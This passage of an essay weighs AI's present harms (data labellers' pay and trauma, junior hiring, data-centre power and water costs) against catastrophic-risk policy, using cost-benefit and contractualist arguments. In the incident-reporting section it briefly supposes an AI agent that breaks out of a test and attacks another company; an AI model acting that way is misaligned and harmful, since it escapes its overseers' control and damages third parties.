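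The pay is low even when the material is horrific. Young people in Nairobi label images of massacres, abuse and suicides for HK$12 (about US$1.50) an hour, according to The Standard's *Labeling the unbearable*. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers and found that men had earned about $200 from their main employer in the previous month, and women about a sixth less. Most earned at least the legal minimum for similar work. But by WageIndicator's estimate, only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover a self-employed data worker's living costs and expenses such as internet access. Women also averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month. The survey's figures are rough because only 57 people responded, during a wave of layoffs.

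The work can also stop without warning. More than a thousand people lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing company. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator says her employer repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months, which left her struggling to pay for rent and food.

The best measurements of psychological harm come from content moderators, who decide what social media companies should remove. Their decisions help train automated filters, though moderation is not always AI work, and Kenyan moderators also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to make ChatGPT safer. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*.

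*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire to measure distress over the previous week among 134 African moderators. Fifty-five per cent had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, and the group scored worse than moderators in other parts of the world. In interviews with 15 of them, moderators blamed their working conditions as well as the content, citing low pay, expired work permits and company wellness programmes that didn't help.

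The researchers recruited people through online groups for moderators, where those with grievances may be more likely to respond, so 55 per cent could be too high for the whole workforce. They also found severe or moderate-to-severe distress in 78 per cent of Meta's moderators and 47 per cent of TikTok's. But every Meta moderator in the survey had left the job, while more than half of the TikTok moderators were still working. Former moderators were more distressed in general, so the gap may have little to do with Meta. The most distressed people may also have been the ones who left. Even half the measured rate would be a serious problem, and employers could address many of its causes.

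Doing something about pay would not be very expensive. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires a rate of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, though that is the company's own account. Suppose an employer raised the pay of 1,000 people from $1.50 an hour to $16, for 45 hours a week:

($16 − $1.50) × 45 × 52 × 1,000 = about $34 million a year

That is a small sum for companies that spend billions of dollars on a single data centre. Paying it might lead them to move or automate some of the work, but they wouldn't have to take the money from research on catastrophic risk.

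### Young people looking for office work

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment among young people comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

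People aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025.

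Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in the US government's monthly household survey and didn't find it. They examined people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment in this group was 7.3 per cent, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), compared with 6.3 per cent in the summer of 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2024. It did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

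Both findings can be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is not unemployed, yet she does not appear on a software company's payroll. If work matters for more than its wages, as Leo XIV's encyclical holds, she may have lost something important even if the café pays well.

Remote work, rather than AI, may explain much of the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI can attribute the effects of remote work to it. The paper uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share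 of new hires who were junior. When the researchers considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

They attribute this to junior employees needing supervision, which is harder to give from a distance. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to remote work. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026).

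However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, partly using data that Lambert and Schindler provided. The declines are largest where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, which remote work would not explain. Their data also run into 2026, when companies were using more capable systems. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

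AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, but nobody can say how much of the 19 per cent it explains. At the companies investing most in AI, however, entry-level employment grew by 12 per cent in the two years after they adopted it, according to a study described in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). That doesn't prove AI creates jobs, since growing companies may be the ones that can afford it.

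The larger claims about jobs are forecasts. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Altman has said he expected more displacement by now. People who reject forecasts of extinction as speculative should be equally careful with forecasts of mass unemployment. However, Fairlie and Wu warn that later graduates could be hit harder than those of 2026 if companies use AI more.

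### Living near a data centre

Data centres can raise electricity bills well beyond their own neighbourhood. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand is highest. The total cost of these payments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year beginning in June 2025. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the new total to data centres, including some not yet built. That is about $140 per person served, although businesses pay part of it. Some households are therefore already paying more because of a forecast of AI's growth that may turn out to be too high.

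Data centres' water use is less alarming nationally than locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

In Memphis, Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines to power a data centre near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry. The turbines release nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone. The company ran some of them before it had an air permit, and in July 2025 the county approved 15. City tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone. Residents have good reason to want better monitoring, though these tests do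 not show whether the turbines have made anyone ill.

AI companies often reply that the technology will more than make up for its environmental harm. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI's benefits for the climate alone will far outweigh the energy it uses. He may be right, but future benefits don't reduce the air pollution that a household in Memphis breathes now.

### The argument that catastrophe is a distraction

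AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from a European group that investigates automated systems, accepts that AI has long-term risks. But it objects to longtermism, which gives the far future so much importance that it outweighs any injury to a worker today. AlgorithmWatch concludes that concern for the present can't simply be combined with concern for the future, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

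This criticism is fair to make of anyone who relies on totals like Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, but it is less convincing against people who worry about extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, including the data workers.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, criticise what they call "calamity thinking" in AI ethics. They argue that dramatic warnings of extinction draw attention away from the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens. They also see a conflict of interest when technology companies lead the debate about the ethics of their own products. And they fear that people who want to protect the distant future could justify violating the rights of people alive today. They recommend taking extinction seriously alongside other dangers.

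Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in a 2024 paper that longtermism and related ideas helped start the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task). They also argue that nobody can properly test such a system for safety, because its purpose has no clear limits, and that the race to build it exploits workers and concentrates power. They want engineers to build systems for specific, well-defined tasks instead.

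This argument is stronger than the complaint about distraction because it traces both problems to the same race. If companies stopped trying to build general systems, as Gebru and Torres want, that would also remove much of the danger that worries Lifland. Some people on both sides could therefore support the same law, even though the two sides give opposite accounts of how the current situation arose.

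AlgorithmWatch also claims that worrying about the far future suits companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. That may be true when a company publishes warnings and carries on as before, but a pause in AI development would threaten that business, and would probably cost the companies far more than paying data workers properly.

Whether work on catastrophic risk makes a data worker in Nairobi worse off depends on which resources are scarce. People can worry about catastrophic risk and present harms at the same time, but a donor can't spend the same dollar twice, and a committee has limited time for hearings.

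### What headlines about extinction do to opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people that tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

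Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first and third experiments they judged how capable AI was of causing each, and in the later experiments they also judged how likely each was and how much it would matter. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

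One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

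The experiments are good evidence that talking about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or jobs, but they don't show how it affects a legislature or a foundation. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could give both dangers ten out of ten, so the ratings didn't force them to choose. They also read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. And they were members of the public, who don't decide which bill gets a hearing or which charity gets a grant.

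Campaigners who worry about extinction may need to appeal to the public's other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that public concern rises when messages mention jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of them work for campaigning organisations or consultancies, so they have a professional interest in which messages are thought to work. If they are right, campaigners against catastrophic risk have a self-interested reason to talk about present harms, although talking about a data worker's problems does not by itself solve them.

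### Whose money, and whose time

AlgorithmWatch's evidence on funding includes a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. That figure alone doesn't show that safety research took money from work on present harms. Showing that would also require knowing how much the work on present harms received and having some idea of what the foundation would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, so if it had spent less on AI safety, the money might well have gone to mosquito nets rather than to data workers.

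That would still be a real loss. William MacAskill, a leading defender of longtermism, concedes that it favours moving resources from problems such as global poverty to preventing extinction, as Jecker and colleagues point out. But this objection differs from the one about people harmed by AI, who mostly need employers to pay them properly and governments to enforce the law.

Governments have discussed catastrophic risk from AI, but US lawmakers have also worked on more immediate issues. By late 2023, existential risk from AI had been discussed at the White House and in Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that opposed talk of an AI doomsday. AlgorithmWatch reports that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The foundation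 therefore had access, but one of the nine forums those senators held in 2023 was about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. One of the few AI laws Congress passed afterwards, the Take It Down Act of 2025, concerns intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated fakes.

California is a better example for the critics. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying entirely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. But the legislature had found time to pass both bills, and Newsom's stated objection was that the workplace bill was too broad. On the day of the veto he also signed a law to protect users of companion chatbots. Lobbying by employers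 explains the veto at least as well as a preoccupation with extinction does.

These examples cover only a small part of what legislatures do, and they can't show which bills went unwritten because staff were busy with something else. But they suggest that work on both concerns can advance in the same place and year.

### Rules that can help with both

Defenders of work on catastrophic risk often reply that the same rules can protect people now and later. Incident reporting is probably the best example. If companies had to tell a regulator whenever an AI system caused serious harm, the regulator would hear about both a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to kill himself and an agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company. Investigating the first would give officials practice obtaining records and questioning engineers, which they would need for the second.

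The answer depends on how legislators write reporting and audit rules. If companies have to report only events that could kill large numbers of people, the regulator won't hear about harm to a single teenager. Similarly, an auditor who checks whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon learns nothing about wages in Nairobi unless the law also requires her to examine them.

Liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, works better for present harms than for human extinction. A moderator with post-traumatic stress can sue, if a court will hear the case and she can afford a lawyer. After extinction, there would be nobody to sue and no court. The threat of lawsuits over smaller accidents could still make companies more careful in general.

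Protecting people who speak out could help address both present harms and catastrophic risk. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that moderators often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which make it harder for them to describe their working conditions. A researcher at a frontier AI company may need to reveal that a safety test went badly. A law that prevented companies from enforcing such agreements against people who report danger could protect both groups, but many outsourced workers would get nothing from it unless it covered employees of contractors abroad.

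### Where the conflict is real

Safety testing can harm the people who do it. Before a model is released, red-teamers try to make it produce dangerous or disturbing material so that developers can prevent it from doing so later. *When Testing AI Tests Us* explains that they see much the same content as content moderators, but must also repeatedly think of ways to produce it and write down how harmful it is. A law that requires more testing will expose more people to this material. Companies could let testers refuse some subjects, move them to other work regularly, and automate the worst tasks. These measures take time and money, and a company facing a testing deadline will be tempted to skip them.

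Slowing AI development could help some workers and hurt others. If AI is the main reason employers hire fewer junior programmers, a slowdown would help graduates. If the main reason is remote work, it would do little for them. In either case, construction workers could lose their jobs at data centres, and demand for data labelling would probably fall. Meta's departure from its Kenyan contract left more than a thousand people without work, and the data workers who spoke to WageIndicator wanted better conditions in their industry rather than an end to it. A government would still have to decide whether it may impose such losses for everyone's safety, and it can't avoid that question by calling the policy good for workers in general.

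How a slowdown in AI affects people near data centres depends on where it happens. Limiting the construction of new sites would slow AI and reduce pressure on local power and water. Export controls could have the opposite effect locally. A company that can't get a licence to supply chips to a site in Malaysia may build in Virginia instead, which could raise electricity bills for the American households the controls are meant to protect.

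Safety rules can also reduce the number of companies in the industry. If every developer of advanced AI had to spend $20 million a year on tests, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent. Some smaller developers would close or sell themselves to larger ones. Data workers would have fewer companies to work for, directly or through contractors, and less power to ask for better pay. Customers would have less choice, and the remaining companies would have more influence over the next set of rules.

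Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe might welcome this, because five companies are easier to supervise than fifty and may find it easier to agree on a slower pace. The government could instead exempt small developers to preserve competition, but a small company might then build a dangerous system with nobody checking it. Basing the exemption on what a system can do, rather than on the company's revenue, would address that danger but bring back some of the burden on small companies. A public laboratory that tested everyone's systems for free would remove that burden, and taxpayers would pay for it.

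## May some people be made worse off so that everyone faces less risk?

Suppose the US government restricts the building of data centres and the sale of AI chips to make deaths from AI less likely. A million workers lose their jobs or have to take worse ones, which costs each of them $200,000 over the rest of their working lives. The policy lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of the country's 330 million people, including the workers. At a VSL of $10 million, that is worth $1,000 to each person:

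Expected deaths averted = 330 million × 1/10,000 = 33,000

Gains = 33,000 × $10 million = $330 billion

Losses = 1 million × $200,000 = $200 billion

The figures are invented, and nobody can measure a real policy's effect on jobs or safety this exactly. First, suppose that AI kills people in many separate accidents, such as wrong doses of medicine and car crashes, and that the policy prevents some of these accidents. It would then almost certainly save between 32,000 and 34,000 people. For each person saved, about 30 workers lose $200,000.

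### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis relies on aggregation, which means adding up different people's gains and losses. Here the total is a gain of $130 billion, so the policy passes. With the same total, it would pass even if 100,000 workers lost $2 million each.

But a dollar matters more to someone who has already lost many. Suppose everyone expects to spend $500,000 over the rest of their life, and measure wellbeing with the bounded formula that Jones used, 7 − 1/c, where c is spending, set to 1 before any loss. A worker who loses 40 per cent of her spending loses 1/0.6 − 1 = 0.67 units of wellbeing. She would lose only 0.4 if every dollar mattered as much as the first one lost. Her loss therefore counts for 1.67 times its dollar amount, which brings the workers' total to $333 billion, and the policy narrowly fails. If people expect to spend $1 million instead, the total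 is $250 billion and the policy passes.

Some philosophers also give priority to people who are worse off, even when two people stand to lose the same amount of wellbeing. If they judge by people's prospects, the workers are worse off, and the policy fails if a dollar lost by workers counts more than 1.65 times as much as a dollar's worth of safety for others. If they judge by outcomes, the worst off are the 33,000 people who die without the policy, and giving them priority strengthens the case for it.

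The workers may also be concerned about their own survival. If one death follows every $108.5 million of lost income, the midpoint of Broughel and Viscusi's range, the workers' losses would cause about 1,800 deaths. Each worker's risk of death would rise by about 1 in 540, while the policy lowers it by 1 in 10,000. Even if the true number of deaths were a tenth of that estimate, the lost income would raise each worker's risk by nearly twice as much as the policy lowers it.

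### Whether five deaths are worse than one

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek (1977) rejects totals of this kind altogether. He imagines having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin to give each person an even chance, even if there were fifty strangers instead of five. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, David can ask for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose only their own life, as David would, so no one would suffer the combined loss.

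On Taurek's view, the government should compare what one worker loses with what one victim loses. Death is the greater loss, but Taurek doesn't think an outsider must always prevent the greater loss. He believes an outsider may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, because the first stranger would be entitled to make that choice himself. Similarly, if a worker may refuse to give up $200,000 to save a stranger, an outsider may refuse on her behalf. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether anything distinguishes the outsider from the man whose arm it is. One difference is that the outsider wouldn't lose the arm. People may reasonably put their own limbs and savings first, but an official has no personal stake in the worker's savings.

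Taurek treats officials differently. In his example, a volcano threatens an island where many people are waiting at the north end and a few at the south, and a Coast Guard captain has time to reach only one group. His ship belongs to everybody, so he has to follow a policy that everybody could have accepted in advance. People who don't know where they will be should all agree to save the larger group, since that gives each person the best chance. But people who already live in the south know that this policy would leave them behind, and Taurek thinks they could hold out for lower premiums or some other benefit. The million workers are like these southerners, because they know before the law passes that it will make them worse off.

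### One complaint at a time

T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, holds that we should act only on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so different people's complaints can't be added together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) says it is unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. An example in *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) shows the theory's appeal. A bystander can stop a driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man, but stopping it will make the passengers late. She should stop it, however many passengers there are.

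Contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare when the outcome is uncertain. The ex ante view compares people's prospects before the outcome is known. The policy would cost a worker $200,000, while rejecting it would deny each other person a risk reduction worth $1,000. On this view, the worker's complaint is 200 times as strong, so the government may not adopt the policy, even if it protected 8 billion people. The policy would have to lower each person's risk by about two percentage points for anyone's complaint to match the worker's.

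Johann Frick defends this way of comparing with a case described in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Suppose life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 to a child called Ann and full health is worth 10. The second vaccine is then worth 9.99 to her, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same goes for every other child, so we can justify the second vaccine to each of them, although about a thousand will die. Scanlon originally compared outcomes instead, but later changed his position and credited Frick.

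The vaccine improves every child's prospects, whereas the policy worsens the workers' prospects. Suppose nobody could tell in advance which million people would lose their jobs. Everyone would have a 1 in 330 chance of losing $200,000, an expected loss of $606, in exchange for safety worth $1,000. On Frick's view, the policy would be justified in this case but impermissible if the government could identify those people in advance.

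Rüger objects to letting so much depend on what people know. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one in each. He will shoot either at the one ordinary glass box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy glass boxes, which will crack and disfigure the people in them. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (9.62 out of 10, against 9.52), so Frick's view implies that we should let him. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should matter. His objection is a good one. In AI policy, Frick's view would even give a government a reason not to find out which workers it was about to hurt.

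If we compare complaints ex post, by how people end up, the strongest complaint comes from someone who would die without the policy. We can't name her, but such people almost certainly exist, and death is a greater burden than losing $200,000. The government must therefore adopt the policy, but it would also have to do so if the policy cost $200 billion and saved only one person. Endörfer discusses a similar problem with air travel. Falling debris will sooner or later injure someone on the ground, and that injury is worse than any passenger's missed trip, so flying seems impermissible on the ex post view.

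The ex post view has another problem if lost income kills some of the workers. Somebody then dies whatever the government does, and if we compare complaints one at a time, we cannot distinguish 1,800 deaths from 33,000 unless we use the number of deaths to break ties, as Scanlon proposed.

### Letting some claims add up

Limited aggregation is a compromise between adding up all competing claims and adding up none. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common beliefs: we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, and we should save one person from death rather than save any number from a very minor harm. His principle allows claims to add up only if they are serious enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with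 which one can sympathize*, proposes that we should count a person's claim if we could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest rival claim.

Most of us could probably sympathise with a worker who wouldn't give up her house and savings to save a stranger. If so, her claim counts even against a death. Using the value of a statistical life (VSL), one death is as bad as 50 losses of $200,000. The policy causes only 30 such losses for each death it prevents, so it passes. If her claim doesn't count, the policy passes more easily. It would fail only if losing $200,000 were more than a thirtieth as bad as dying, which someone who had spent years out of work might well believe.

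We can also apply limited aggregation to prospects, and then we have to ask whether a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is relevant to the loss of $200,000. Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across a road where drivers can't see far ahead. He should cross, despite a very small risk that a car will kill him, so tiny risks don't count against a likely death. But it is much less clear that Harry would have to take a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, roughly an American's yearly risk on the roads, to save a stranger $200,000. If he may refuse, there is a case for counting the 330 million small claims, which together outweigh the workers' claims by $330 billion to $200 billion.

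### If everyone lives or dies together

Suppose now that, instead of separate accidents, the threat is a single catastrophe that would kill all 330 million people, and that the policy lowers its probability by 1 in 10,000. The policy still averts 33,000 expected deaths, but there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the workers lose their money and the policy saves nobody, and a 0.01 per cent chance that it saves everybody.

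| View | Separate accidents | One shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up dollars | Adopt | Adopt |
| Priority to the worse off, by prospects | Reject if the workers' dollars count for over 1.65 times as much | Same |
| Priority to the worse off, by outcomes | Adopt | Adopt |
| Taurek, for public policy | Offer terms the workers could accept | Same |
| Contractualism, ex ante | Reject | Reject |
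| Contractualism, ex post | Adopt | Reject |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Depends on whether small risks count against $200,000 | Same |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Adopt, unless losing $200,000 is over a thirtieth as bad as dying | Depends on whether small risks count against $200,000 |

Curran uses an example to explain why the ex post verdict changes. A philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but Arthur is almost certain that it will save nobody, so he cannot tell the ten patients that he let them die to save fifty others. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million complaints to reflect how unlikely the research is to make a difference, which makes each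 far weaker than a patient's. In the workers' case, the same discount reduces a complaint of death to $1,000, as in the ex ante comparison.

We could decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them. Curran replies that this would rule out any new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, however small his risk and however many passengers it helped.

The change of verdict is still hard to accept. Suppose that the country consists of 33,000 towns of 10,000 people, and that each town faces an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction, which the policy removes. The policy has a 96 per cent chance of saving at least one town, so the ex post view supports it. If the country instead consists of 330 cities of a million people, the chance of saving anyone falls to 3 per cent and the ex post view no longer supports the policy. Each person's risk and the number of expected deaths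 are the same in both cases. Curran answers that expected deaths matter only as a guide to what will probably happen, and so to what we can say to the people who lose. But an official could truthfully tell a worker that the policy gave everyone a slightly better chance of living, and we accept that kind of justification for a fire station that may never be needed.

Curran admits that her argument would also count against much protection from natural disasters. She still thinks a plausible moral theory should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks and require us to save the man on the track, but she suspects that no consistent theory can do both. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* draws the practical conclusion that contractualism favors the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that provides mosquito nets.

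These verdicts depend on how much the policy lowers the risk, not on how high the initial risk was. A policy that cut everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by five percentage points would be worth roughly $500,000 to each person if we could scale up the VSL that far. Each person's complaint would then be stronger than a worker's, and even the ex ante view would favour the policy.

### A known worker and an unknown victim

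In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to a named child who needs an operation, but hardly notice when a cut in hospital funding causes a few more deaths. The workers in the example have names and can appear on television, but even if the policy works perfectly, nobody will be able to identify the people it saved.

Frick has tried to justify some preference for identified lives. His chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* considers whether governments with limited budgets may treat people who already have AIDS when prevention would save more lives. On the ex ante view, a patient who will die without treatment has a much stronger claim than someone whose risk of infection would fall slightly. This is a reason to help people in great danger, whether or not we know their names. A trapped miner is usually both identified and at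 high risk of death, so it is easy to confuse the two.

Rüger separates them by changing the vaccine example. Suppose a vaccine is certain to fail for a thousand children with a particular gene. We have tested everybody, but a computer fault destroyed the results, so nobody knows which children have the gene. Frick's view permits this vaccine but would forbid it if we knew who those children were. The same thousand children will die either way. If recovering the test results can't make the vaccine worse, then knowing who the children are shouldn't by itself give them a stronger claim.

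Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends a different distinction, between people who certainly exist and people who may not. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because you owe a justification to the person facing the gun, while the box may contain nobody to owe one to. By this reasoning, a government could put the workers ahead of future generations who may never exist. But the 330 million people at risk from AI certainly exist, as the workers do, so it couldn't put the workers ahead of them.

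Knowing who will lose does have one practical advantage. A government can consult a million workers, retrain them and send them money, but it can't do this for the unknown victims of an accident that hasn't happened.

### Using people, or hurting them by the way

Many people think it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. One way to tell which it is is to ask whether the policy would still work without the harm. If all the workers found equally good jobs the next morning, companies would still build fewer data centres and everyone would be just as safe, so the workers' loss is a side effect. It would be a means if the government forced them to test dangerous AI systems for years without pay, because their unpaid work would produce the safety. Kant's idea that persons have dignity counts much more against forced labour than against limits on construction.

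However, this distinction doesn't settle whether the policy is fair. Taxes use people's money as a means, and most of us accept them if everyone pays a fair share. If the government took $200,000 from each of a million workers to fund safety research, they could reasonably ask why so few people should pay to protect the whole country. They could ask the same thing if the loss were a side effect. The government also has to look for a less harmful way to reach its goal. If phasing in the limits over five years would provide the same safety and reduce each worker's loss to $50,000, the government could hardly excuse the larger loss as unintended.

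### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists often approve a policy if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This is the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after two economists who proposed versions of it in 1939. The policy considered here passes, since the winners could pay the workers $200 billion and keep $130 billion worth of safety. But the test doesn't require the winners to pay anything, so a worker who has lost her house may get no compensation.

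Suppose the government does compensate the workers, and raises the $200 billion with an equal tax on all 330 million people. Everyone, including the workers, pays $606 and gets safety worth $1,000, and the workers also get their $200,000 back, so each person is better off by $394 in expectation. The total gain is still $130 billion, because the payments only redistribute money. But the workers no longer have a complaint, so the ex ante view now supports the policy, as it supported the riskier vaccine. This holds for both the shared catastrophe and the separate accidents. Taurek's southerners could accept such terms too.

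To fund the payments, a family of four would owe $2,424 in cash and get safety in return. A poor family can't spend safety, so it might reasonably prefer to keep the money. The government could tax people according to income instead, but some richer people would then pay more than the safety was worth to them. Collecting taxes also has costs, but these would cancel the whole gain only if they reached 65 cents for every dollar paid to the workers.

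Workers also have good reason to doubt that they will be compensated. In 1962 the United States created a programme for people who lost their jobs to imports, but it stopped approving new groups of workers in 2022. Once a restriction is in force, a government needs the workers' support less. It would be safer to put the payments in the same law as the restriction and start them before the restriction takes effect, which is possible here because the workers' losses are predictable.

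Deciding on compensation is harder when each person has only a small chance of being harmed. Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris from an aeroplane hits him. Ten million people like him each face a one in a million risk of this injury. If losing an arm calls for $1 million in compensation, the ex ante view can justify paying each of them only $1 in advance, so Jeb gets $1 for the loss of his arm. Endörfer calls this callous and argues that Jeb is owed compensation for the injury he actually suffers. He thinks the ex post view can explain why, and that compensation also allows that view to permit more useful but risky activities than its critics suppose.

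### Whether developers may impose the risk

The workers object that others are imposing a serious loss on them without their consent. But if AI developers are creating a risk of catastrophe, they are also imposing a serious loss on everyone else without consent. A company that raises each American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 imposes a loss worth $1,000 on each of them, or $330 billion in total, which equals the value of the policy. It also exposes billions of people abroad to the same risk.

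Someone who defends the workers on Frick's grounds can't simply turn the same argument against the developers. If a 1 in 10,000 risk is too small to justify taking away one person's livelihood, it is probably also too small to justify denying someone a livelihood, or a medicine, that AI would provide. The answer changes if the danger is greater. Avoiding a risk of one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each person, half of what a worker loses, and Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is far more serious than losing $200,000. Avoiding the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is worth only $38,000. These figures cover the danger from the whole industry, and any one company might be responsible for a small part of it.

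In other respects, the objection applies more strongly to developers. A government can compensate the workers, but nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. The workers can vote against the government that restricts their industry, which people abroad can't do. Developers also create the danger and expect to profit from it. But the workers' loss is certain, while the catastrophe may never happen. Many of the people at risk, such as the woman of seventy waiting for a cancer drug, may also want the developers to continue.

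Developers can reply that all innovation imposes some risk on people who didn't agree to it. Early cars killed pedestrians, and electric wiring still causes fires. If everyone exposed to a risk had to consent, a single person could stop anybody from driving or flying, and we would all be worse off. Endörfer cites Elizabeth Ashford's argument that avoiding every risk to people who don't benefit from an activity would be extremely burdensome. The workers can't demand unanimous consent, because that would also let any one of them block a safety law.

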